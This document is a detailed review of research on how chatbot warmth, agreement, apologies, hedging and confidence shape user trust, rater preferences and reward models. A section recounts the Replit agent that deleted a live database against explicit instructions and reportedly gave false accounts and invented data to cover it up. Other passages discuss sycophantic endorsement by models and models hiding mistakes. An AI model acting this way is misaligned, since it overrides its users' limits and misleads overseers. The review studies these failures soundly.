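Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Fiske and colleagues, however, report that warmth counts for more than competence when people judge each other. The questions differ, because an overall opinion of a person depends heavily on whether that person means well, while trust in a source of information depends more on its competence.

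The ratio also depends on how strongly the researchers varied each quality. A chatbot instructed to be barely competent gives visibly poor replies, and everyone in the study could compare them with good ones. Raters often have a harder time telling good answers from bad ones. The wrong suggestions about mirrors and elephants were as coherent as the right ones, so a strong preference for competence would not have helped anyone reject them.

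Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth increased trust in a chatbot, with no sign that the increase differed between competent and incompetent chatbots. This is modest support for the idea that warmth raises trust regardless of competence, because the study had few participants, their average age was about 21, and they rated their trust in the chatbot rather than the truth of particular answers.

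Trust rose by 0.54 points between minimal and medium warmth, and hardly at all beyond that. If this pattern holds elsewhere, experiments that add compliments and emojis to an already pleasant chatbot will show small effects, because both versions are already warm enough to produce most of the gain. *The Decision to Verify* reports one such experiment.

### A warm assistant that argued against experts

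In a second experiment by the same team, extra warmth made the assistant less persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gave 407 people in the UK a fictional scenario in which the city of Harborview is considering automatic flood barriers. A panel of experts recommends setting money aside to cover the risks, at the expense of other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

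Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone. In the warm versions, it praised the participant's question and added emojis. In the tailored versions, it explained its points through analogies from the participant's own work, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, participants made their decision and rated the experts again.

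The assistant that was neither warm nor tailored reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on the 100-point scale, and tailoring alone did so by a similar amount. When the assistant was both warm and tailored, the effect was only 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The decisions showed no such pattern. Among participants who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they had. Identical arguments moved more than half of them, and the manner of delivery made no detectable difference. (The assistant also had the last word, since the experts never got to reply.)

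Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the warm assistant's weaker influence. Praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The warm answers were also easier to read. Once the researchers added length and readability to their analysis, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant. This doesn't show that readability was the cause, because the warm style itself changed readability.

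The study was also rather small for effects of this size. The researchers calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20 for warmth, but the effect they found was 0.15. Statistically significant effects in underpowered studies tend to be overestimates.

One team found that warmth increased agreement with a chatbot in a first experiment (p = .030) but reduced a chatbot's influence in a second (p = .031). The tasks may explain the difference, since people looked up facts in the first experiment and weighed arguments on a matter with no correct answer in the second. One or both results may also be due to chance. The second experiment cannot measure false acceptance, because neither the experts nor the assistant was wrong.

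### Friendliness without agreement

Friendly chatbots often agree with their users, so an apparent effect of warmth may be an effect of agreement. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. To study agreement and flattery separately, Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two were complimentary and two had a neutral manner. In each pair, one chatbot shifted its position to match the participant's opinion, while the other kept a balanced view.

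Participants found a neutral chatbot more authentic and trusted it more when it changed its position to agree with them, but they found a complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it did the same. However, compliments themselves raised trust by giving people a stronger sense of social presence.

Sun and Wang had anticipated that the effects of such signals might not simply add up. People may take one friendly signal at face value but suspect an ulterior motive when a chatbot both praises them and gives in to them. This is worrying because it means compliments can serve as a warning. If a developer removed the flattery from a model that still gave in to its users, people might trust it more.

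The experiment did not fully separate tone from agreement. The complimentary tone included praise for participants' own views, and calling an opinion thoughtful and responsible usually suggests some agreement with it. The topic also has no established correct answers, so the experiment measures trust but cannot show whether that trust was deserved.

Agreeing with users can do harm even without any factual error. Cheng and colleagues published three experiments in *Science* in 2026 on endorsement, which means agreeing with a user's account of events or moral judgement, as distinct from comforting them. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. (If people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60.) Among the experiments' 2,405 participants,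 validating advice made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. They still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

In those experiments agreement increased trust, whereas it reduced trust in Sun and Wang's complimentary chatbot. One possible reason is that users can see a chatbot shift its position during a conversation, but they get no such clue when advice takes their side from the start. People may also be less suspicious when a chatbot agrees with them about their own quarrels than about driverless cars.

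The *Science* result is the more troubling of the two for people who rate answers. A reply can comfort a user after an argument with a friend and still tell her that she owes the friend an apology. If she rates that reply below one that takes her side, she is rewarding endorsement, and removing the warm words from both replies would not fix the problem. Warmth and endorsement are also hard to separate in practice, since training a model to sound warmer can make it affirm more false beliefs, according to work that Wu and colleagues review.

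### Where warmth fails or backfires

People often choose the less human-sounding answer. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured human-like tone in more than 400,000 examples from records of human preferences and chatbot use. Their measure relies on an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how naturally a text follows "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

human-like tone = log [ P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text) ]

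A positive score means that the text sounds more like a particular person talking. "Hello!" scores above zero, and a string of computer code scores below zero.

Among answers to the same prompt, the preferred ones tended to have lower scores. In a smaller user study, people complained that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers wordier and less informative. They also found phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" misleading, because a language model can't imagine a feeling.

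Human-like tone correlated strongly with warmth, so raters' preference for less human-like answers seems to count against the idea that warmth earns better marks. But the measure of human-like tone also reflects other qualities. One of the paper's examples contrasts "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" with "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." The second is friendlier but also less certain, so a rater who prefers the first may be rewarding confidence. Texts that scored high for human-like tone also tended to use less analytical language, so raters may have preferred the less human-like answers for their substance.

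The researchers then trained a model to sound less human, and report that it performed no worse. Human annotators preferred the less human-like answers, which they found denser in information and more accurate about what a language model can do. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers deliberately changed the tone. But training can change content along with tone, and annotators who preferred denser answers were partly judging content.

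Sympathy from a chatbot can backfire more than pleasantries do. University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes three experiments by Han, Yin and Zhang, published in *MIS Quarterly* as "Bots with Empathy". Customers with a service problem dealt with a chatbot that acknowledged and mirrored their negative feelings. One experiment used a live chatbot based on a language model. A human employee can calm a customer by saying "I share your frustration", but such messages from the chatbot often provoked reactance, the irritation people feel when something intrudes on them or threatens their control. Customers then judged the chatbot less competent, rated the service lower and were less satisfied with it.

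Cheerfulness appears less harmful, but the evidence for its benefits is weaker than its popularity with designers suggests. The University of South Florida (2022) reported that in an earlier study Yin also co-authored, service chatbots that expressed positive feelings ("I am excited to do so!") did not necessarily make customers more satisfied. Yin attributed this to people not expecting chatbots to have feelings.

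A halo effect would have raised perceived competence, not lowered it. The drop resembles the stereotype of groups that people see as nice but not smart. The measurements in *HumT DumT* are consistent with this, since human-like text scored low on social status, and status is a good predictor of how competent people think a group is.

Kadambi and colleagues, by contrast, found that cognitive empathy raised trust, although it also involves a chatbot recognising what someone feels. Their participants were having a conversation that the researchers had set up, and nothing had gone wrong for them. For an annoyed customer who wants a refund, a sentence about her frustration is one more thing to read before she gets it. A rater who scores a transcript of that exchange isn't waiting for a refund and may find the same sentence considerate, so her scores may not show how much it annoyed the customer.

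## Experiments on apologies and other signs of sincerity

Unlike a sympathetic message about the user's troubles, an apology is about the chatbot's own mistake, so it can make the chatbot seem honest as well as kind. Admitting doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") or claiming to feel regret ("I feel terrible about this") can also make it seem honest.

People usually risk or lose something when they apologise or admit doubt. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *The Organizational Apology* describes apologising as uncomfortable and risky because it involves a loss of power or face. An adviser who admits doubt may lose the client to someone who sounds surer. A person who expresses deep regret will look worse if she does the same thing again. These risks and losses discourage people from saying such things without a reason, so listeners can learn something when they do. Research by Ohtsubo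 and Watanabe, cited in *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), found that people saw apologies as more sincere when the person apologising gave up more to make them.

A language model has no social standing to lose, so one more apology does it almost no harm. Its developer, however, may lose customers if the model admits too many faults.

Statements that take little effort to produce can still be informative if they occur more often when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and expresses doubt about 12 of those and 12 of the 80 right ones. Half of its doubtful answers are then wrong, compared with about 11% of the rest, so a reader should check the doubtful ones first. If it instead expresses doubt about 30% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, 20% of the doubtful answers are wrong and so are 20% of the others, so the reader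 can't use the doubt to decide which answers to check.

AI models often apologise after the user has already pointed out the error. By then, the user needs to know whether the next answer will be better, so an apology is informative if the model tends to change its behaviour afterwards. People can check what the model does next, even though they can't directly check a claim to feel regret.

### Trust after an apology

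Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot making a mistake. Participants then saw two apologies from the chatbot at a time and picked the one they preferred. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm the mistake might have done. The same correction followed all three.

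| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a reservation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Nursing or teaching suggested to a woman who likes problem solving | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over both others |
| Citation of an article that does not exist | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

About half of the reasons people gave for choosing an explanatory apology mentioned the explanation. But a model can write an explanation as easily as an apology. In the citation example, the chatbot explained that it generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it in real time. If that is true, Alice had as much reason to doubt the replacement citation as the original.

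In the experiment, the replacement was always right and Alice always thanked the chatbot for it, so participants risked nothing by choosing the apology they liked best. Because every version contained an apology, the results show which kind people prefer but not whether apologising works better than correcting the mistake without one.

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary, describes two experiments on apologies after bad advice. Participants estimated weights or scored attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. After some accurate advice, the adviser made an obvious error and then gave no apology, a simple apology or an apology with a reason. The main measure was "weight of advice", or how far participants moved their own estimates towards the adviser's.

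According to the summary, a simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In the weight task, reliance recovered more when the AI blamed the data it had received than when it admitted its own limitations. These results are only a tentative guide, because they are second-hand and the tasks are unlike most chatbot requests.

An earlier online study of 37 people, *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, seems to point the other way. Participants found AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. But that study measured opinions of the agent, and the weight task measured whether people followed its advice. Someone can think well of a tool for admitting it cannot handle certain images and still sensibly stop using it for those images. It is more worrying if the tool falsely blames its data, because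 people may then keep relying on it when they should not.

Stated trust also did not match behaviour in an experiment with 261 people that TU Dortmund describes. After a simulated failure, conversational agents tried to repair trust either in a human-like way or by explaining what had happened. Both approaches restored stated trust to a similar degree, but more people continued to use the agents that explained the failure. Continued use is good for users only if the agent has stopped failing, and neither trust nor continued use measures whether it has.

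Expressions of feeling can backfire. In *When customers know it's AI*, participants judged identical replies to complaints about food deliveries. They saw the AI as competent in routine cases, but reacted badly to its human-like language when the situation was emotionally charged, especially when they knew an AI had written it. Perhaps people value such words less when they know they took no effort to write. The result fits the University of South Florida experiments, in which sympathy from a chatbot irritated customers.

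People can like an empathic apology from a chatbot without believing that it has feelings. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants about chatbots in general, participants stressed in about two-thirds of their comments that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions. Participants still preferred empathic apologies to rote ones overall, and those who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic ones.

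These experiments measured users' trust, reliance, opinions and preferences, but not the scores that raters give to answers known to be right or wrong. One experiment had people choose between two apologies, which resembles a rater's task, but both options contained the same correct answer. A direct test would attach the same apology to right and wrong corrections and compare each with an unapologetic version. It would show whether the apology raises scores and whether it makes raters more likely to accept a wrong correction.

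Research on users also has gaps. *AI apology* (2025), a review of studies published between 2020 and 2023, calls for more attention to long-term outcomes. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors*, note that research on AI doctors has rarely examined how to repair trust after a failure, although misplaced trust in them could do serious harm.

### Admissions of doubt

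Answers that seem candid can also make people more careful. Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person admission such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", while another group saw impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers assigned the admissions at random, so their presence was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

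Participants who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who never saw it express doubt. Their own answers were also more accurate, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%. Doubt expressed impersonally had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

The table separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Because there were only two possible answers, the share of people who gave the AI's wrong answer equals the share who got the question wrong.

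| Group and type of answer | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Never saw doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% |

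These figures give a rough estimate of discrimination (d′), which in the first-person group was 1.26 for answers that expressed no doubt and 1.29 for answers that did. Admitting doubt moved the threshold about a fifth of a standard deviation towards rejection but barely changed discrimination, as expected for a phrase assigned at random.

The difference between groups is larger. For participants who never saw doubt, d′ was 0.76, so the first-person group did better even on answers that expressed no doubt. Seeing a few expressions of doubt may have made people more careful throughout. The first-person group reported searching the internet more often (27.0% compared with 19.1%), but this difference was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues call the breakdown by correctness exploratory, and d′ calculated from group averages is only approximate.

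The admissions hardly changed participants' beliefs about the AI's trustworthiness, and participants' willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A developer who wants people to keep using an AI therefore has a reason to remove the phrase that helped them avoid mistakes.

Of the 186 participants who saw the system express doubt, 102 took it at face value and thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected other motives, such as wanting to appear thoughtful or avoid liability. Kim and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately add expressions of doubt to make false information more persuasive.

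Other experiments support the finding that doubt reduces reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The unsure explanations in the Steyvers experiment had a similar effect.

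The gain in accuracy has less support, since the Steyvers experiment did not find one. The type of question may explain the difference. Steyvers used multiple-choice questions, whereas Kim used yes-or-no questions, so participants who rejected a wrong answer were left with the right one. Kim's participants could also look things up.

The AI in Kim's experiment was right only half the time, and people who never saw its answers were the most accurate, at 74.2%. If the AI were more accurate, doubt expressed at random would more often lead people to reject a right answer. Microsoft, where most of Kim's team worked, includes first-person doubt among its design techniques, but it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with users.

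### Comparing apologies with actions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change the code. It apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part", according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). It also said that it had "panicked" and ignored clear instructions, in screenshots described in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

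Some parts of this frank-sounding admission deserve more trust than others. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database. No record could confirm that the agent had panicked, and the word "panic" makes the deletion sound like a momentary lapse when it may have been a fault that would recur. The agent also claimed that the data was gone for good. Jack Vanlightly writes on his blog that Lemkin ignored this claim, restored an earlier version and got his data back.

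Before the deletion, the agent had already written an apology email at Lemkin's request. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he complained the email contained lies or half-truths. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up what it had done.

Much of this is one customer's account, and secondary accounts conflict. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated", refers to permanent data loss, which contradicts Vanlightly's account. An overseer in Lemkin's position would do better to check the logs and backups than to rely on the agent's own account.

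Ufeoshi and colleagues compared apologies with actions more systematically, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their standard version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives none and the other receives 10. The researchers told two copies of the same model what had supposedly just happened, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's decision and then asked both for their next moves.

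The table shows whether each model's apologies depended on whether it was at fault, and whether cooperation followed. The middle column is the apology rate when only the model had defected minus the rate when only its opponent had. It covers the version where models also saw the previous round. The last column combines the versions with and without that history.

| Model | Difference in apology rate (percentage points) | Cooperated after apologising for its own defection |
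|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +97 | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | +95 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +14 | 73% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 | 48% |

Claude's apologies for its own defection did carry some information, because it cooperated only 41% of the time when it had not apologised. Gemini and GPT-5.5 almost always apologised after defecting, so there are too few cases without an apology for a useful comparison.

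An apology from Mistral could be a sign that it would defect. After both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it did not. When only its opponent had defected and it saw no earlier history, both copies of the model apologised and then defected in all 30 trials.

The researchers also let models back up an apology by taking on some of the opponent's penalty. After one player had defected, such apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were followed by mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral were not. These offers were probably not sacrifices in the human sense, since the penalties were only numbers in a prompt and the experiment ended after the next move. The models also chose when to apologise, so the experiment cannot establish whether apologising had any effect. Still, similar words can predict different behaviour in different models, and a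 rater cannot see this from the words alone.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to train models to admit faults more reliably. OpenAI has worked on training models to give a "confession" separate from the answer, which it scores for honesty. A single score for both could reward a model for hiding a mistake, or for apologising so gracefully that the rater forgives it. If admitting a fault does not lower the score for the answer, the model has less to gain from hiding it.

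The approach still depends on the scorer knowing what the model did. Checking whether a cited article exists is easy, but finding a subtle error in a long analysis is much harder, and a scorer who misses the error may reward a confession that omits it. A model may also fail to report a mistake it has not detected. The way to judge confessions is therefore to compare how often they follow faulty answers with how often they follow sound ones. Confessions that followed 90% of faulty answers and 5% of sound ones would be very useful to an overseer, even if they expressed no regret.

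## What preference data and reward models show

Developers record which of several answers people rate higher. This preference data covers only a fraction of what a model writes during training, so developers use it to train a reward model that predicts how people would rate the rest. The reward model can then give higher scores to answers in a tone that raters favour, even when no person has read those answers.

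### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives each answer a single score. Raters often say only which of two answers they prefer, so developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a paper on biases in reward models, use it in this form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

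The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it 95%.

During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that those scores gave to the rater's actual choice. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used this penalty for the reward models they trained on comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences*. If the preferred answer scored 0.4 higher than the other, the penalty is 0.51, and if it scored 0.4 lower, the penalty is 0.91. Training lowers the average penalty by raising the scores of answers with features that preferred answers tend to share, which may be accuracy or friendliness.

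Suppose, using invented numbers, that being right adds 1.0 to an answer's score and warmth adds 0.6. Raters compare a neutral right answer with a warm wrong one. Those who miss the error reward the warm answer for both warmth and being right, so it scores 1.6 and the neutral answer scores 1.0.

| Raters | Score of neutral right answer | Score of warm wrong answer | Right answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
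| Notice the error, ignore warmth | 1.0 | 0 | 73% |
| Notice the error, like warmth | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Miss the error, like warmth | 1.0 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Half notice, all like warmth | – | – | 48% |

If half of the raters notice the error, the right answer loses slightly more often than it wins. About 60% would have to notice the error for the right answer to win half the time, and the crowdworkers in the Hosking experiment caught a far smaller share of errors when answers sounded assertive.

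Missed errors also reduce the weight of correctness in a reward model. When both answers are neutral and half the raters miss the error, those who notice it choose the correct answer 73% of the time and the others choose at random, so the correct answer is chosen 62% of the time overall. A reward model trained on those choices would give correctness a value of about 0.47 instead of 1.0. The value of warmth would stay at 0.6, because every rater can see a friendly opening. Warmth would then count for more than correctness, even if raters liked it no more than before.

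A reward model can turn a split of 48% to 52% into a much more lopsided result. In best-of-n, the method Bansal and colleagues used, a language model writes several answers and the one with the highest score becomes the output. A reward model that had learned this split exactly would score the warm wrong answer about 0.09 higher, which is enough to beat the right answer every time.

Dropping ties can also exaggerate a preference for warmth. Bansal and colleagues removed ties before training because the formula can't use them. Suppose 100 raters compare a warm and a neutral version of the same right answer, and 60 call them equal, 26 prefer the warm version and 14 prefer the neutral one. Without the ties, the warm version wins 65% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.6, even though most of the raters had no preference.

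Which answer people favor also depends on whether they score answers individually or compare them. Bansal and colleagues separately collected scores out of seven and side-by-side comparisons for the same answers, and human raters' scores and comparisons disagreed in 58% of 500 pairs. Much of this is probably noise, because a pair counted as a disagreement even if both answers scored seven and one won the comparison, and individual annotators matched the majority verdict on comparisons only about 63% of the time. But some of it may reflect what raters pay attention to. In certain pairs, people gave the denser answer the higher score but preferred the more accurate one when they saw both together.

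### What PRISM raters rewarded

The PRISM data show which features a large group of ordinary raters rewarded in unedited replies. Chen and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt, adjusting for which of 21 models wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how many rating points, out of 100, were associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature of the reply | Change in rating |
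|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases ("great question", "I completely understand") | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases ("please be careful") | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Cheerful and approving words were associated with almost no gain. This agrees with *HumT DumT*, which found that people often prefer the less human-sounding answer, and it counts against the idea that raters reward friendliness in general.

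This is weaker evidence about warmth than it looks, though. The sentiment measure rates how positive the language is, so a kind reply to a grieving person could score low because it mentions death. Adjusting for the model can also hide an effect of warmth. If one of the 21 models was warmer than the rest in everything it wrote, and people liked it for that, their preference would be counted as an effect of the model rather than of its warmth.

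Positive sentiment may also have helped in some conversations and hurt in others, which an average would hide. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each feature's weight varied between conversations. For positive sentiment, the standard deviation was 0.14, compared with an average weight of 0.23 for length. Validation phrases showed no such variation and seem not to have mattered.

The list of refusal phrases includes "I am sorry, but", so the penalty for refusals may partly reflect dislike of apologies, but the analysis can't separate that from dislike of getting no answer. The penalty was 1.18 points smaller in conversations on controversial topics than in conversations on topics of the participant's own choosing, perhaps because people expect a chatbot to hold back on controversial topics.

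Chen and colleagues could have learned little of this by asking participants what they valued. Before chatting, participants rated the importance of various qualities. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100 and factuality 88.7. The survey did not ask about length, formatting or sentiment. Participants who ranked a quality higher gave hardly any more weight to the text feature meant to measure it (0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). Their priorities also did not predict how much they would reward length or lists, or penalise refusals. A statistical model using only the replies' features, their position and which AI model wrote them correctly predicted 65.8% of choices between pairs, and adding participants' stated priorities did not detectably improve it.

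People who said they cared more about a quality did give higher scores to models that other participants had found strong on it. Concrete requests were informative too, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length. But a developer cannot tell from a statement as general as "I value accuracy" whether someone will reward a longer or a friendlier answer.

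### Plain, emphatic and hedged statements

An earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024), examined assertiveness in both an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the data behind it. The researchers gave the model questions about capital cities, each paired with one of 30 common answer openings. They then compared its scores with how often people in their experiment had relied on answers with such openings.

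| Wording | Example | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's..." | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic | "I'm certain it's..." | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's..." | −1.86 | 10% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, differences of this size would make a plain statement beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time and an emphatic one 96% of the time. People's choices were much less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues counted emphatic and hedged wording in four datasets used to train that reward model. Annotators had chosen plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They had chosen hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

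The reward model may have exaggerated a mild preference. The test also scored openings that stopped before giving any answer, and a model trained on complete answers may score such fragments erratically. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the three styles rank than of how far apart they are.

This order mostly fits the claim that raters reward confidence, even though the most confident wording did not come first. People took plain statements as confident, both here and in the Rathi experiment, and annotators marked down expressed doubt. Assertive answers can therefore outscore cautious ones, as Hosking and colleagues found, even if nobody likes emphasis for its own sake.

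Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after RLHF. The models hedged more than they emphasised certainty before RLHF and did the opposite afterwards, although annotators showed no preference for emphasis that would explain the change. The same distinction may explain it. Most of the prompts asked the models to express how certain they were, and a model that has learned to avoid hedging can do little in response except sound sure.

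A reward model that penalises hedging whether or not the answer is right discourages a signal that people can learn to use well. In another of the paper's experiments, participants earned a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and saw the result after every question. Every emphatic answer was right and every hedged one was wrong. After about 20 questions, participants relied on emphatic answers 99% of the time and on hedged ones about 1% of the time. The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to screen out careless participants, so the figures for everyone would be somewhat less extreme.

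### What correlations cannot show

Annotators who marked down hedged texts may have been judging accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models exam questions, the models got 53% right where they used emphatic wording and 32% where they hedged. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who noticed every error, valued being right at 1.0 and ignored tone would choose the emphatic answer over the hedged one 55% of the time at those accuracy rates, because it is more often correct. That gap is at least as large as the one between emphatic and hedged texts in the preference data.

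The entire penalty on hedging could therefore reflect a preference for accurate answers. The accuracy rates don't establish this, because they come from different models and questions than the preference data. The preference data include raters' choices but not which answers were right, so they are equally consistent with raters disliking hedging itself.

A correlation of zero can mislead in the same way. If a friendly opening adds 0.6 to an answer's appeal, but friendly answers tend to omit a detail that would also add 0.6, friendly and plain answers will win equally often. A researcher would find no link between warmth and ratings even though warmth made the answers more appealing. This could have happened in PRISM.

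Adjusting for more features doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of how warmth affects raters' preferences. A sympathetic sentence makes a reply longer, which can make it look more thorough. When an analysis includes both length and sentiment, as Chen and colleagues' did, it attributes any resulting increase in preference to length. That increase counts as an effect of warmth if warmth means everything that follows from including the sympathetic words, but not if it means only the words themselves.

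### Agreement and flattery

Some early evidence on sycophancy was also correlational. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied preference datasets and five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the results, answers that matched the user's stated view often got higher preference ratings, and training a model to earn such ratings could make it less truthful. Agreement can be confounded with accuracy, because when the user is right, an answer that agrees is also accurate. Agreement is also a matter of content, so rewarding it does not in itself reward a particular tone.

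Bharadwaj and colleagues edited answers to test for causal effects rather than just correlations. A language model rewrote each answer to strengthen one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. It then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any other changes the model tended to make would appear in both.

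They took this procedure from *RATE* (2024), which also contains a good example of its limits. One original text is a lukewarm film review that calls the story a jumble of subplots. The first rewrite made the sentiment negative, and the second made it positive again, turning the jumble into "a masterful blend of narratives". Because sentiment is the content of a film review, a rewrite can't change the sentiment without changing the content.

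To test sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that revealed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers took the majority's choice. They gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters.

- People preferred the sycophantic version about 50% of the time.
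- The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.
- The LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

People were evenly split, though with only 100 pairs the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 40% and 60%. The reward models look well behaved by comparison with the LLM judges, but their average is deceptive. They disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs, which is not much better than tossing a coin. They favoured sycophancy about as often as people did, but frequently in different places. (Further training meant to teach them to reject it raised the disagreement to 44%.)

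The sycophantic edits also changed more than tone. In the paper's sample pair, the plain answer is that exercise has several health benefits "as shown by research". The sycophantic version praises the user's question as insightful and doesn't mention research. A person who preferred the plain answer may have done so more because it mentioned research than because she disliked the praise.

Newer editing methods may reduce this problem. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a ten-point scale to compare the quality of edits that add or remove a feature of an answer. When a language model simply rewrote the text, one grader gave it 9.38 for adding a feature but only 7.97 for removing one, which suggests that removing a tone cleanly is harder than adding it. The paper's own method raised the removal score to 9.32. But the graders were also language models, which can judge tone very differently from people.

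*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that people mildly disliked the five features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model fairly strongly favoured them (+0.36). Reward models differed from people most over jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed on more than half the pairs, so the averages are weak evidence about warmth or flattery.

Annotators slightly favored jargon in the training data. When only one of two answers had jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models amplify slight imbalances like this one, as the OpenAssistant model may have done with hedging.

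### Features that nobody chose in advance

All of these audits tested features that the researchers already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learned the features from the data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers can then describe those features in words and check which ones predict people's choices.

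Movva and colleagues found that a small number of readable features explained much of people's preferences in each of the seven datasets they studied. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten and gave the example of a reply in several paragraphs with headers. In votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, a preference that a developer may not want a model to learn. PRISM also shows a penalty for refusals.

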